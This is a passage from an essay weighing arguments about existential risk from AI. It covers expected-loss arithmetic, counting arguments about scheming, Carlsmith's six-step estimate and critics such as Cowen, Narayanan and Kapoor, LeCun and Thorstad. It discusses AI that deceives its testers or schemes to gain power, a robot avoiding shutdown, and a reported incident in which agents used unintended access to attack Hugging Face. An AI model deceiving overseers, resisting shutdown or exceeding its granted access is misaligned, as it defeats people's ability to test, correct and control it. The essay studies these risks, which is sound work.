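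The same debate followed the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which some people thought might create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote the safety analysis, spoke of a probability below 10^−40. The equations may give that figure, but it can't be a sensible level of confidence, because nobody is that sure of having used the right equations.

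Ord and colleagues argue that uncertainty is more likely to raise than lower a risk estimate that is already close to zero, because nearly every other value is above it. They accept that the reverse holds for estimates close to one. The chance of error therefore matters as much for Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of catastrophe as for a physicist's assurance of safety. If an argument puts the risk of catastrophe at 99 per cent but has a 90 per cent chance of being sound, and the risk is otherwise 5 per cent, the estimate should fall to about 90 per cent.

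The third premise needs the most support. In the worked example, almost the entire answer came from the 5 per cent, which the formula gives no way to estimate. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an essay on the same idea, gives a case where the premise fails. We may have misunderstood how a lottery works, and it may even be rigged, but we have no more reason to think it was rigged for Bob than for any other player, so his chance of winning stays tiny. Ord and colleagues similarly note that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two worries cancel out.

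So this argument can't establish a danger from ignorance alone. There must be some reason to think that a mistake would matter, and for AI the obvious candidates are the arguments about goals and control. The argument also has much less effect on the sort of estimate people actually make about AI. If a safety report put the risk at 1 per cent, the same assumptions would raise the figure only to 1.4 per cent.

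It does suggest what a good case for safety would look like. Suppose that developers had a second argument, independent of the first and also 90 per cent likely to be sound. The chance that both were unsound would be 1 per cent, and the risk in the example would fall from about 0.5 to about 0.05 per cent. The Geneva safety analysis took a similar approach, arguing first that tiny black holes would evaporate, and then that we would be safe even if they didn't, partly because dense stars have survived bombardment by cosmic rays. For an AI system, two arguments that both relied on how it behaved in tests would not be independent, since a system that deceived its testers could make both unsound.

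### No second attempt

People make most technologies safe by learning from accidents. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA redesigned the faulty booster joints and flew again. The fourth argument is that some catastrophes leave nobody in a position to do this:

1. People can't recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control and do better next time.
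2. The loss would be at least as great as the deaths of everyone alive.
3. The seriousness of a risk depends on the size of the loss as well as its probability.
4. So even a small credence in such a catastrophe is enough to make the risk serious.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched, engineers warned that the cold could make its rubber seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

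Price thinks the acceptable risk for AI should be far lower than for a shuttle. He suggests a comparison with commercial flying, which he estimates has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and calls that rate a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species.

Price concludes that people who want to set aside the danger from AI bear a much heavier burden of proof than people who want to take it seriously. Here he follows the philosopher Heather Douglas, who notes that emergency rooms admit many patients with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because sending home someone who is having a heart attack is much worse. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price's claim is about what we should do, and it doesn't make the catastrophe any more probable.

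An expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Consider a one-year delay in developing AGI, and suppose, purely for illustration, that the extra research would cut the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. With eight billion people alive, the delay saves

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

lives in expectation. That is about the population of Switzerland or a little less, from a change in probability too small for anyone to measure.

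But a delay could also lead to deaths, since AGI might cure diseases. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, waiting a year would mean six million more deaths. The research would save eight million lives in expectation, so the delay is only just worthwhile. If the research reduced the risk by half as much, it would save four million lives in expectation, and the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

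Counting future generations changes the result. If extinction also prevented the lives of 80 billion people who would otherwise have been born, the delay would save 88 million lives in expectation, far outweighing the six million. Ord and colleagues think this loss of humanity's future may be the largest part of what is at stake. Philosophers disagree about whether failing to create people is a loss, and someone who thinks it isn't will find the argument from irreversibility much less convincing.

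The argument from irreversibility also risks proving too much. If any probability of disaster, however small, justifies action, anyone can demand anything by describing a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry but replies that it doesn't apply to AI, where the probabilities that experts claim are very far from tiny. The reply is fair, but it means the argument works only if someone first shows that the probability isn't tiny, either from estimates or from one of the other arguments.

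### Who relies on which argument

The Center for AI Safety published the most famous warning on 30 May 2023, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers to society such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and other well-known people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

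The statement gives no mechanism, probability or date. It was meant to make extreme risks easier to discuss, and its brevity let people sign it for different reasons. The signatures are good evidence that many experts took the risk of extinction seriously in 2023, but not that any one of the four arguments is correct.

Hinton has since explained his reasons more clearly, and he makes the argument from control in his remark about the baby and its mother. Common Dreams reports that he recently said the US Congress has "maybe a year" to act before it is too late.

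Amodei doesn't fit neatly under any of the four. In January 2026 he thought disaster plausible but not inevitable because AI is unpredictable, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. That sounds like a fear of the unknown, but he also named particular dangers, including an AI seizing power and individuals making biological weapons. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls the belief that doom is certain both false and self-fulfilling.

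He also has doubts about the argument from goals, complaining that it contains a hidden assumption that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. A commenter in the forum discussion *on the adolescence of technology* answered that this is a conclusion people have argued for carefully, not a hidden assumption.

By September, Amodei's position had hardened. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on the industry to slow down so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which he feared could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" (quoted in Banyan Hill's *This AI Insider Is Sounding the Alarm*). The other was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

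The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's warning that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents might set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A disaster on that scale would be terrible but not existential. His larger fear depends on what more capable agents with the same faults would do.

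Alexandr Wang's warning of 22 November rests almost entirely on the argument from control. He warns of unconstrained self-improvement and finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He adds that progress in nearly every field could become too fast for people to understand or monitor. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* reports that he attributed the Riemann proof partly to an "alien mind" that humans don't understand.

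Difficulty imagining something is a weak reason to think it impossible, and Wang himself doesn't seem to think it's impossible. The next day he wrote that "this path is not inevitable", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). Common Dreams reports that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, broadly agreed with the warning but objected that Wang hadn't said that Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so.

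### A known danger or the unknown itself

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares, Amodei, and Wang each describe a way things could go wrong. They fear that outcome rather than uncertainty itself, though they are uncertain about much else. Ord and colleagues' formula and Price's slogan don't specify a mechanism, and would apply equally to a collider or a new virus. They are guides to treating a danger whose probability we don't know well, once we have some reason to suspect it.

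The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström comes closest to fearing the unknown itself. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, at first took Amodei's proposal to mean slowing down to 50. In November, Amodei offered a 14-day wait after training each new leading model before Anthropic uses it for research on improving AI, and Häggström revised the figure to 85.

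Even this driver knows that there is a canyon nearby. On a road he knew nothing about, the same fog would give him a reason to slow down but a much weaker reason to abandon the journey. In the case of AI, the reason to think there is a catastrophe to avoid comes from some version of the argument about goals or the argument about control.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says it is a mistake to think of building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their systems. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. Häggström doubts that anyone could find the point of danger in time while development continues. People who fear what nobody has thought of tend to ask for a halt because, unlike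 people who fear a particular mechanism, they can't say which test or safeguard would reassure them.

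## The case that uncertainty does not establish an existential risk

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) that if nobody can foresee what AGI will do, that includes whether it will destroy humanity. He writes that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels had much idea what they would bring, and that nobody is good at predicting the longer-term results of radical technological change. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely and extinction as one distant possibility among many.

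Cowen also suggests why clever people argue themselves into fear. Destroying is easier than creating, so a story that ends in destruction is shorter and easier to imagine than one about how a transformed society keeps functioning. This is a fair warning about a bias, but if destroying really is easier, that also gives us some reason to expect destruction.

### Whether ignorance is reassuring

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to infer that everything will be fine because "we have no idea what will happen". Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. We would have no idea what it would do, but we would still worry.

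Alexander tries and fails to repair Cowen's argument. One could list a hundred things the aliens might want, such as to trade, study us or convert us to their religion, and say that killing everyone is only one of them, so it has a 1 per cent chance. But the items needn't be equally likely, and anyone could halve the figure by thinking of another hundred. We also can't treat the chance of a danger as zero until somebody proves the danger exists. Alexander says that doctors made this mistake early in the coronavirus pandemic, when they took the lack of studies on human-to-human spread as a reason to relax.

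Alexander and Cowen disagree less than their tone suggests. Alexander put the chance of existential catastrophe at 33 per cent, so he thought people would probably be all right. Cowen accepts that the risk is possible, favours work on alignment and has funded some of it.

Cowen doesn't rely on ignorance alone, either. He also argues that the relative safety and slow technological change most Americans have known were going to end anyway, so the real choice is between kinds of upheaval, and AI at least offers large benefits, including help against other existential risks. This is the better half of his argument, though Alexander mostly doesn't address it. But here Cowen predicts that the good will considerably outweigh the bad and that countries won't cooperate to slow AI down, which are the kind of forecasts he says nobody can make.

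We also can't infer how fast to go from the lack of a standstill. Cowen thinks we have little choice about the speed. In summer 2026, he wrote in The Free Press that "not much" could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI.

Cowen has since challenged people who fear AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, answers that people worried about AI safety have given him mostly optimistic investment advice, such as buying Nvidia shares, and that it paid off well. Cowen's challenge can test whether these people understand how fast AI is improving, but not their belief in extinction, because no investor would survive to profit from that prediction.

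Another objection is that fear of the unknown would count against nearly every invention. The economics writer Noah Smith points out in *My thoughts on AI safety* that one can argue for unforeseen catastrophe from genetic engineering, social media or even video games, which might entrance people so much that they stop having children. This objection works against fearing AGI only because its effects are unknown, but much less well against fearing it for a particular reason. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith writes that he later became much more worried about AI killing people.

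### Counting possible goals

One such reason is that few of the goals an AI might have would leave room for people. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attack a version of this argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They target the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while it plans to gain power. According to this argument, a very wide range of goals could lead a model to scheme and do well in training, whereas a model that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to do well. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

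Belrose and Pope answer with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. Suppose developers train a neural network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs, and a function could return any of 19,999 answers for each pair outside the examples. Nearly all the functions that fit the examples are therefore wrong on almost every other pair, so by counting, the network should memorise its examples and fail on new sums. Yet networks do learn to add. Researchers have deliberately produced some networks that fit their examples but fail on new cases, by rewarding that failure, but ordinary training doesn't produce them.

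Both counting arguments use the *principle of indifference*, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour one. The trouble is that the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose we know nothing about what a future AI will care about:

- If we divide the possibilities into "it cares about people" and "it doesn't", the chance that it doesn't is 1/2.
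- If we divide them into "it cares about people", "it cares only about mathematics", "it cares only about money" and "it cares about nothing", the chance that it doesn't care about people is 3/4.

We learn nothing new about the AI between the first line and the second. Someone more hopeful could lower the figure by counting each way of caring about people as a separate possibility.

Finer or more careful divisions don't always help. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. "Random" has no definite meaning here until we specify how the chord is chosen. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose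 the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

Alexander's argument has the same difficulty. He writes that someone totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50 per cent. But if bloxors might instead be plain or mottled, and each of these three statements gets 50 per cent, the probabilities add up to 150 per cent. His objection to the list of a hundred starship scenarios is in effect the same one Belrose and Pope make about goals, but directed at an optimist.

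Defenders of counting arguments reply that they don't need every goal to be equally likely, because even if we give simpler goals more weight, goals that include human welfare will get a small share unless we add a special bonus for them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* answers with an example from biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small fraction would give it legs, yet it wasn't hard for natural selection to produce legs. An AI's goals likewise depend on what its training selects for, which we can't learn by counting possible goals.

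A better reply is that overfitting is easier to detect than scheming. A network that has only memorised its examples fails on new sums, and its developers notice. A capable schemer would answer them correctly, because correct answers help it get through training whatever its goals are. So the success of ordinary training at avoiding overfitting is weak evidence that it also avoids scheming.

Readers of Belrose and Pope's essay also discuss an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level. The agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed this. Training can therefore instil the wrong goal when two goals lead to the same behaviour, but a little variety in the training levels can prevent this, at least if the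 developers know which goals they need to distinguish.

Belrose and Pope doubt that an AI has a goal hidden behind its behaviour. They think goals are a way of describing patterns in what a system does. They borrow the example of a frog that snaps at flies, which are also small black dots, and deny that there is a precise inner fact about whether the frog is after flies or black dots. The distinction makes no difference in the frog's pond, but it would in a place full of black dots that weren't flies, and people who fear AI worry about unfamiliar conditions of this kind.

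Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is very low, "perhaps 0.1% or less". Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but doesn't show that it is this unlikely. They also offer some separate evidence. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. The low estimate depends on how well such evidence holds for much more capable models. Whether or not this estimate is right, the argument from control would still stand, because it doesn't rely on counting goals.

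### Numbers that nobody can check

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that governments may restrict people's freedom on the basis of probabilities that nobody can justify. They don't think it is wrong in principle to put a probability on a unique event.

Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Physics also gives a rough idea of how large an impact has to be to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk of extinction by AI have no such basis, because there are no past cases that are similar enough and no theory that experts can rely on. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate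 Soares in particular present no theory that data could refute.

That leaves the forecaster's judgement, which we might trust if she had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor show why a record helps little here. Suppose that one forecaster always states the true probability of an event, and a second does the same except that she never goes below 1 per cent. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster outscores the second under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. The first rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high.

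Molly Hickman gives the most direct reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, so she had an interest in the matter. She argues that people who refuse to give a number still rely on an unstated model of the future, and that words such as "negligible" only hide it. Her example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February 2022. On Metaculus, the probability of an invasion before 2023 was 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 and jumped to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The example shows that numbers can be more useful than confident prose, but wars have many precedents, so it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's point about extinction.

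Hickman is on firmer ground when she says that a policy implies a number. Suppose that a restriction on AI would do as much harm as a million deaths and would halve the chance that everyone dies. With eight billion people alive, it prevents more deaths than it costs if

0.5 × p × 8,000,000,000 > 1,000,000,

which is true whenever p, the chance of extinction without the restriction, is above one in 4,000. A government that counts only lives and rejects the restriction is acting as if p were lower than that, whether or not it ever writes down a figure.

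Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that governments should consider more than the number of lives at stake. They hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions. Huw Price uses a comparison to emergency rooms to argue that the burden is on those who want to set the danger aside. Estimating the risk can't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether needlessly limiting freedom is worse than ignoring a real danger.

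But Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know which policies raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor's more careful recommendation is to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked, reasonably, whether such policies should also be good enough if the risk is high.

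### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give a positive reason for calm in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can control, not something like a separate species. TheAI they describe could still be important, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

Part of the case is that technologies spread slowly. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, illustrates the stages with an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion comes only when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Diffusion can take decades, which gives people time to find faults.

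The other part is a distinction between ability and power. A system may be extremely good at a task without being able to change much in the world, and people decide what to connect it to. A business wouldn't let an AI run its factories until it had done well at smaller jobs. An AI that would take an order for paperclips as permission to seize the world's steel would presumably have already failed at a smaller job, such as ordering stationery. This is a good answer to the fear of a powerful system that takes instructions too literally, but it is less convincing about a system that does every small job well so that it will be given a large one.

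Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their view in 2026, with some adjustments. In February the Berkman Klein Center (2026) reported that they and their co-authors had proposed measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability was lagging behind accuracy. In May, they and colleagues criticised the lack of evidence for Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system, but accepted that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

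The same month, Kapoor and Narayanan answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked whether AI is normal (Thompson, 2026). Thompson agrees that AI has affected jobs slowly. He is more worried about its dangers, because it develops abilities that even its developers don't anticipate, and he thinks this justifies extraordinary action by governments. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, published in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, since criminals can use AI without waiting for companies to reorganise around it. But they think attempts to keep dangerous AI out of people's hands would fail. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the main techniques for building AI are widely known and rivals can catch up within months. They would rather strengthen society's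 defences.

That essay, which is mostly about people misusing AI, appeared about two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In the attack, the agents used access that nobody had meant to give them, which poses a difficulty for a theory that people decide how much power AI gets. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) puts the incident in a more familiar category. "Normal accident" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that is almost bound to happen in a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, since Perrow thought that some technologies prone to such accidents, including nuclear power, should be abandoned.

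### LeCun on the desire for power

Yann LeCun denies that intelligence brings a desire for power. He has often said that the people who most want to rule others are not the most intelligent. He thinks the drive to dominate comes from our evolution as hierarchical social animals. Orangutans are also clever, but they live mostly alone and show little interest in dominating one another. An AI has no such ancestry, so it would seek to dominate only if somebody built it to.

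In a public exchange with LeCun in 2019, Stuart Russell answered that a robot told to fetch coffee would have the same reason as Bostrom's pi machine to avoid being switched off. LeCun replied that designers can add safeguards to a machine's objectives and correct its faults as they appear, and that giving a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards would be very foolish.

LeCun is probably right that AI won't directly inherit a primate's ambition, but language models do learn from human writing, which is full of people who want power. He and Russell disagree more about what engineers can do than about how machines would behave. If developers can reliably limit what a system pursues, Russell's robot will let someone switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute that developers can do this for systems whose goals come from training rather than from a line of code.

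### Thorstad on growth and on the value of the future

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI will improve itself fast enough to leave people far behind. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters haven't given evidence to match. Good ideas tend to get harder to find. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Ability also doesn't grow in proportion to resources. Computing power has grown exponentially, while chess programs' ratings and the accuracy of weather forecasts have improved roughly linearly.

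METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which counts somewhat against him. But a doubling isn't an explosion, and much of his case is about whether acceleration can last. If he is right, people will have more time to prepare and a sudden loss of control becomes less likely, though machines that overtook us over fifty years could still end up in charge.

Thorstad's other criticism is aimed at the claim that preventing extinction is worth almost any price because the future is so large. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) he considers a simple model in which each century that humanity survives has the same value v, and each century carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

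v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged, the gain is f times the value of one century, however high the risk per century is. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the expected value of the future is four centuries' worth, and removing all of this century's risk raises it to five. The gain is only one century's worth because the people we save face the same risk in every later century. Someone who thinks the risk is higher in every century should therefore expect a less valuable future to protect.

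Toby Ord and others avoid this conclusion by arguing that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will later fall. If the risk is 20 per cent this century but only 0.1 per cent in every later one, removing this century's risk adds 200 centuries to humanity's expected future. A well-aligned superintelligence might make later centuries that safe. But someone who argues from our ignorance of AGI's distant effects can't consistently predict that one. None of this changes what people now alive could lose, which is reason enough for them to care about a risk of a few per cent.

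### Tiny probabilities and the cost of waiting

The economist Robin Hanson complains in *AI Risk Again* that people who fear AI often let the size of the disaster make up for its tiny probability, as in Pascal's mugging. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, which holds that believing in God is rational even if the chance that he exists is tiny, because the reward is infinite.

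One proposed solution is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. But if we face ten million unrelated dangers, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing everyone, we would ignore them all, even though the chance that at least one happens is about 63 per cent. Another is to put an upper limit on how bad any outcome can be, but then, near the limit, a disaster that kills a billion billion people counts as hardly worse than one that kills a billion. Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution.

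A more practical difficulty with AI is that the stakes are vast whether or not AGI is delayed. Suppose that other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, carry a 0.02 per cent chance of extinction each year, and that AGI would halve it. Delaying AGI by ten years would then add about 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction. The delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the extinction risk from AGI by more than that. Counting trillions of future people doesn't change the comparison, because it multiplies both sides equally.

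People who consider only the interests of those alive today have another reason to move quickly, because nearly everyone now alive will die within a century unless medicine improves enormously. Nick Bostrom, whose work did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, wrote in 2026 that developing it is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. By that analogy, it is reasonable to delay the operation while the surgeons improve, but not indefinitely, and the best time to operate depends on how quickly they are improving.

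### A low credence or no credence

LeCun gives reasons for a lower credence in catastrophe, as do Thorstad, who has doubts about growth, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who separate ability from power. Cowen's agnosticism and the complaint that nobody can check the numbers imply instead that no well-founded credence exists. People often use both kinds of objection together, but someone who says the chance of catastrophe is unknowable can't also say it is small. They also have as much reason to distrust a company's assurance of safety as a prediction of catastrophe.

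The lack of an exact credence also matters less for some decisions than for others. Suppose we can say only that the chance of extinction is between 0.1 and 20 per cent. A restriction that halves the risk but does as much harm as a million deaths is justified if the chance is above one in 4,000, and the whole range is above that. If the restriction did as much harm as a hundred million deaths, it would be justified only if the chance were above 2.5 per cent, and a government would need a better estimate or some other way to decide.

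## How probabilities of catastrophe are estimated

People usually estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe in one of three ways. They multiply the chances of the steps that would lead to it, repeat that calculation many times with different inputs, or ask forecasters and researchers for their opinions. All three methods have produced figures near 5 or 10 per cent, but modest changes in the inputs or the questions greatly alter those figures.

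### Multiplying the steps

The best-known calculation is in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which breaks one route to catastrophe into six claims about the world by 2070. The claims concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how they could gain power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each claim, assuming the earlier ones are true.

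| Claim, by 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
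| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith explains each figure. For example, he put the third claim at only 40 per cent partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many faults before anyone used a system, unless the system hid them. He thought people would probably get warnings before the fourth claim came true, but he was pessimistic about countries cooperating. The fourth claim's threshold of a trillion dollars in damage is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, so the gap between the fourth claim and the fifth is large.

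The first claim is a forecast that such systems will arrive. If we assume they already exist, the other five credences multiply to 7.9 per cent, which is only about half as much again as Carlsmith's figure. The rest of the disagreement is about what happens after they arrive.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 per cent. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first three credences and five to each of the next two is enough to double the original figure, to 10.1 per cent. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high inputs, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he says his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, partly with his mood. His reviewers' figures for the same steps differed even more, giving totals from far below 1 per cent to more than 70 per cent.

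### Whether long chains give answers that are too low

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one common error in multiplying the probabilities of successive steps the "multiple-stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, and these underestimates compound when multiplied. Six steps at 95 per cent each multiply to 74 per cent, but six at 80 per cent multiply to 26 per cent.

People also find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier steps had come true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, we would know that the developers' tests had failed and that governments had not acted on the warnings in time. The chance of things getting much worse should be higher in that world than it seems to us now, and a forecaster who overlooks this will underestimate the probability of the fifth claim.

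In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. At even odds for each, Trump's chance was about 2 per cent. He won, which doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong, but surviving the first few stages was surely evidence that he could survive the later ones.

Carlsmith accepts that these biases may affect his figure. He also agrees that a catastrophe could happen without all six claims being true, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound even for the kind of danger he describes, and it leaves out people misusing AI. But he replies that forecasting the conclusion directly has its own bias, because it can hide how many things must go wrong together for some outcomes to happen.

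He also tried a version with three claims, to which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and another that asked about things going well instead of badly. Both again implied a risk of about 5 per cent. He admits that this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six claims. Giving the short and long versions to different people and comparing their answers would be more informative.

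### Spreading uncertainty over each step

Carlsmith's headline calculation uses one number for each step, although he is unsure of all of them. In 2022 Froolow, a writer with a background in health economics, published a model that used a range of opinions instead. Froolow asked 42 people in the AI risk community how likely they thought each step was, in a version that had no 2070 deadline and assumed that AGI would be invented. Fourteen of them considered themselves at least marginally expert.

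A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had earlier used the method to ask whether we should expect to see alien civilisations.

About half of the 5,000 results were below 3 per cent, and roughly one in twenty was 50 per cent or more. Froolow's headline figure, a measure of the typical result, was 1.6 per cent. The ordinary average was just under 10 per cent.

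The two differ because one low number can shrink a product by a larger factor than one high number can raise it. Six steps at 60 per cent multiply to 4.7 per cent. If one of them falls to 10 per cent, the product drops to 0.8 per cent, a sixth of what it was. If that step rises to 100 per cent instead, the product reaches only 7.8 per cent. Random picks therefore give many very small products and a few large ones, which raise the average.

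We can see the same effect with just two estimates. Suppose that 0.1 per cent and 20 per cent are equally credible. Their arithmetic mean is

(0.001 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.1005,

or about 10 per cent. Their geometric mean is

√(0.001 × 0.2) ≈ 0.014,

or about 1.4 per cent, which is 14 times the lower estimate and a fourteenth of the higher one.

Which mean is right depends on what the two estimates describe. For example, a coin toss might decide which of two urns a ball is drawn from. Each urn holds 1,000 balls, of which one is black in the first urn and 200 are black in the second. The ball will be black about 10 per cent of the time, so a person betting on black should use the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean would put black at 1.4 per cent and any other colour at 89.4 per cent, which don't add up to 100. Froolow avoided that problem by taking the geometric mean of the odds instead of the probabilities,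 but for these urns that still puts black at only about 1.6 per cent.

The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend when the two figures are different people's guesses about the same urn. Many forecasters use it to combine opinions, though others dispute that it is best. Froolow's inputs were opinions of this kind, but Froolow concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent, which treats the 5,000 results as if they were possible worlds. I think the average of nearly 10 per cent is the better guide for anyone deciding how much a precaution is worth. Froolow cared more about the whole spread than about either summary, and suggested spending more on finding out whether the risk is low or high.

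Taking the probability of each step from a different person is also likely to make the average estimate too low, because people who think alignment is hard probably also think that a misaligned AI would be hard to stop. Suppose one person gives 10 per cent to both steps of a two-step argument, and another gives 90 per cent to both. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 1 and 81 per cent, which average 41 per cent. Mixing their answers at random also gives two results of 9 per cent, which lowers the average to 25 per cent.

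The estimate also depends on the model's list of steps being right. In a later essay, Froolow allowed for the possibility that people solve alignment before dangerous AI arrives, and the estimated risk fell by about a third. Adding a missing route to catastrophe would raise the estimate.

### Asking forecasters

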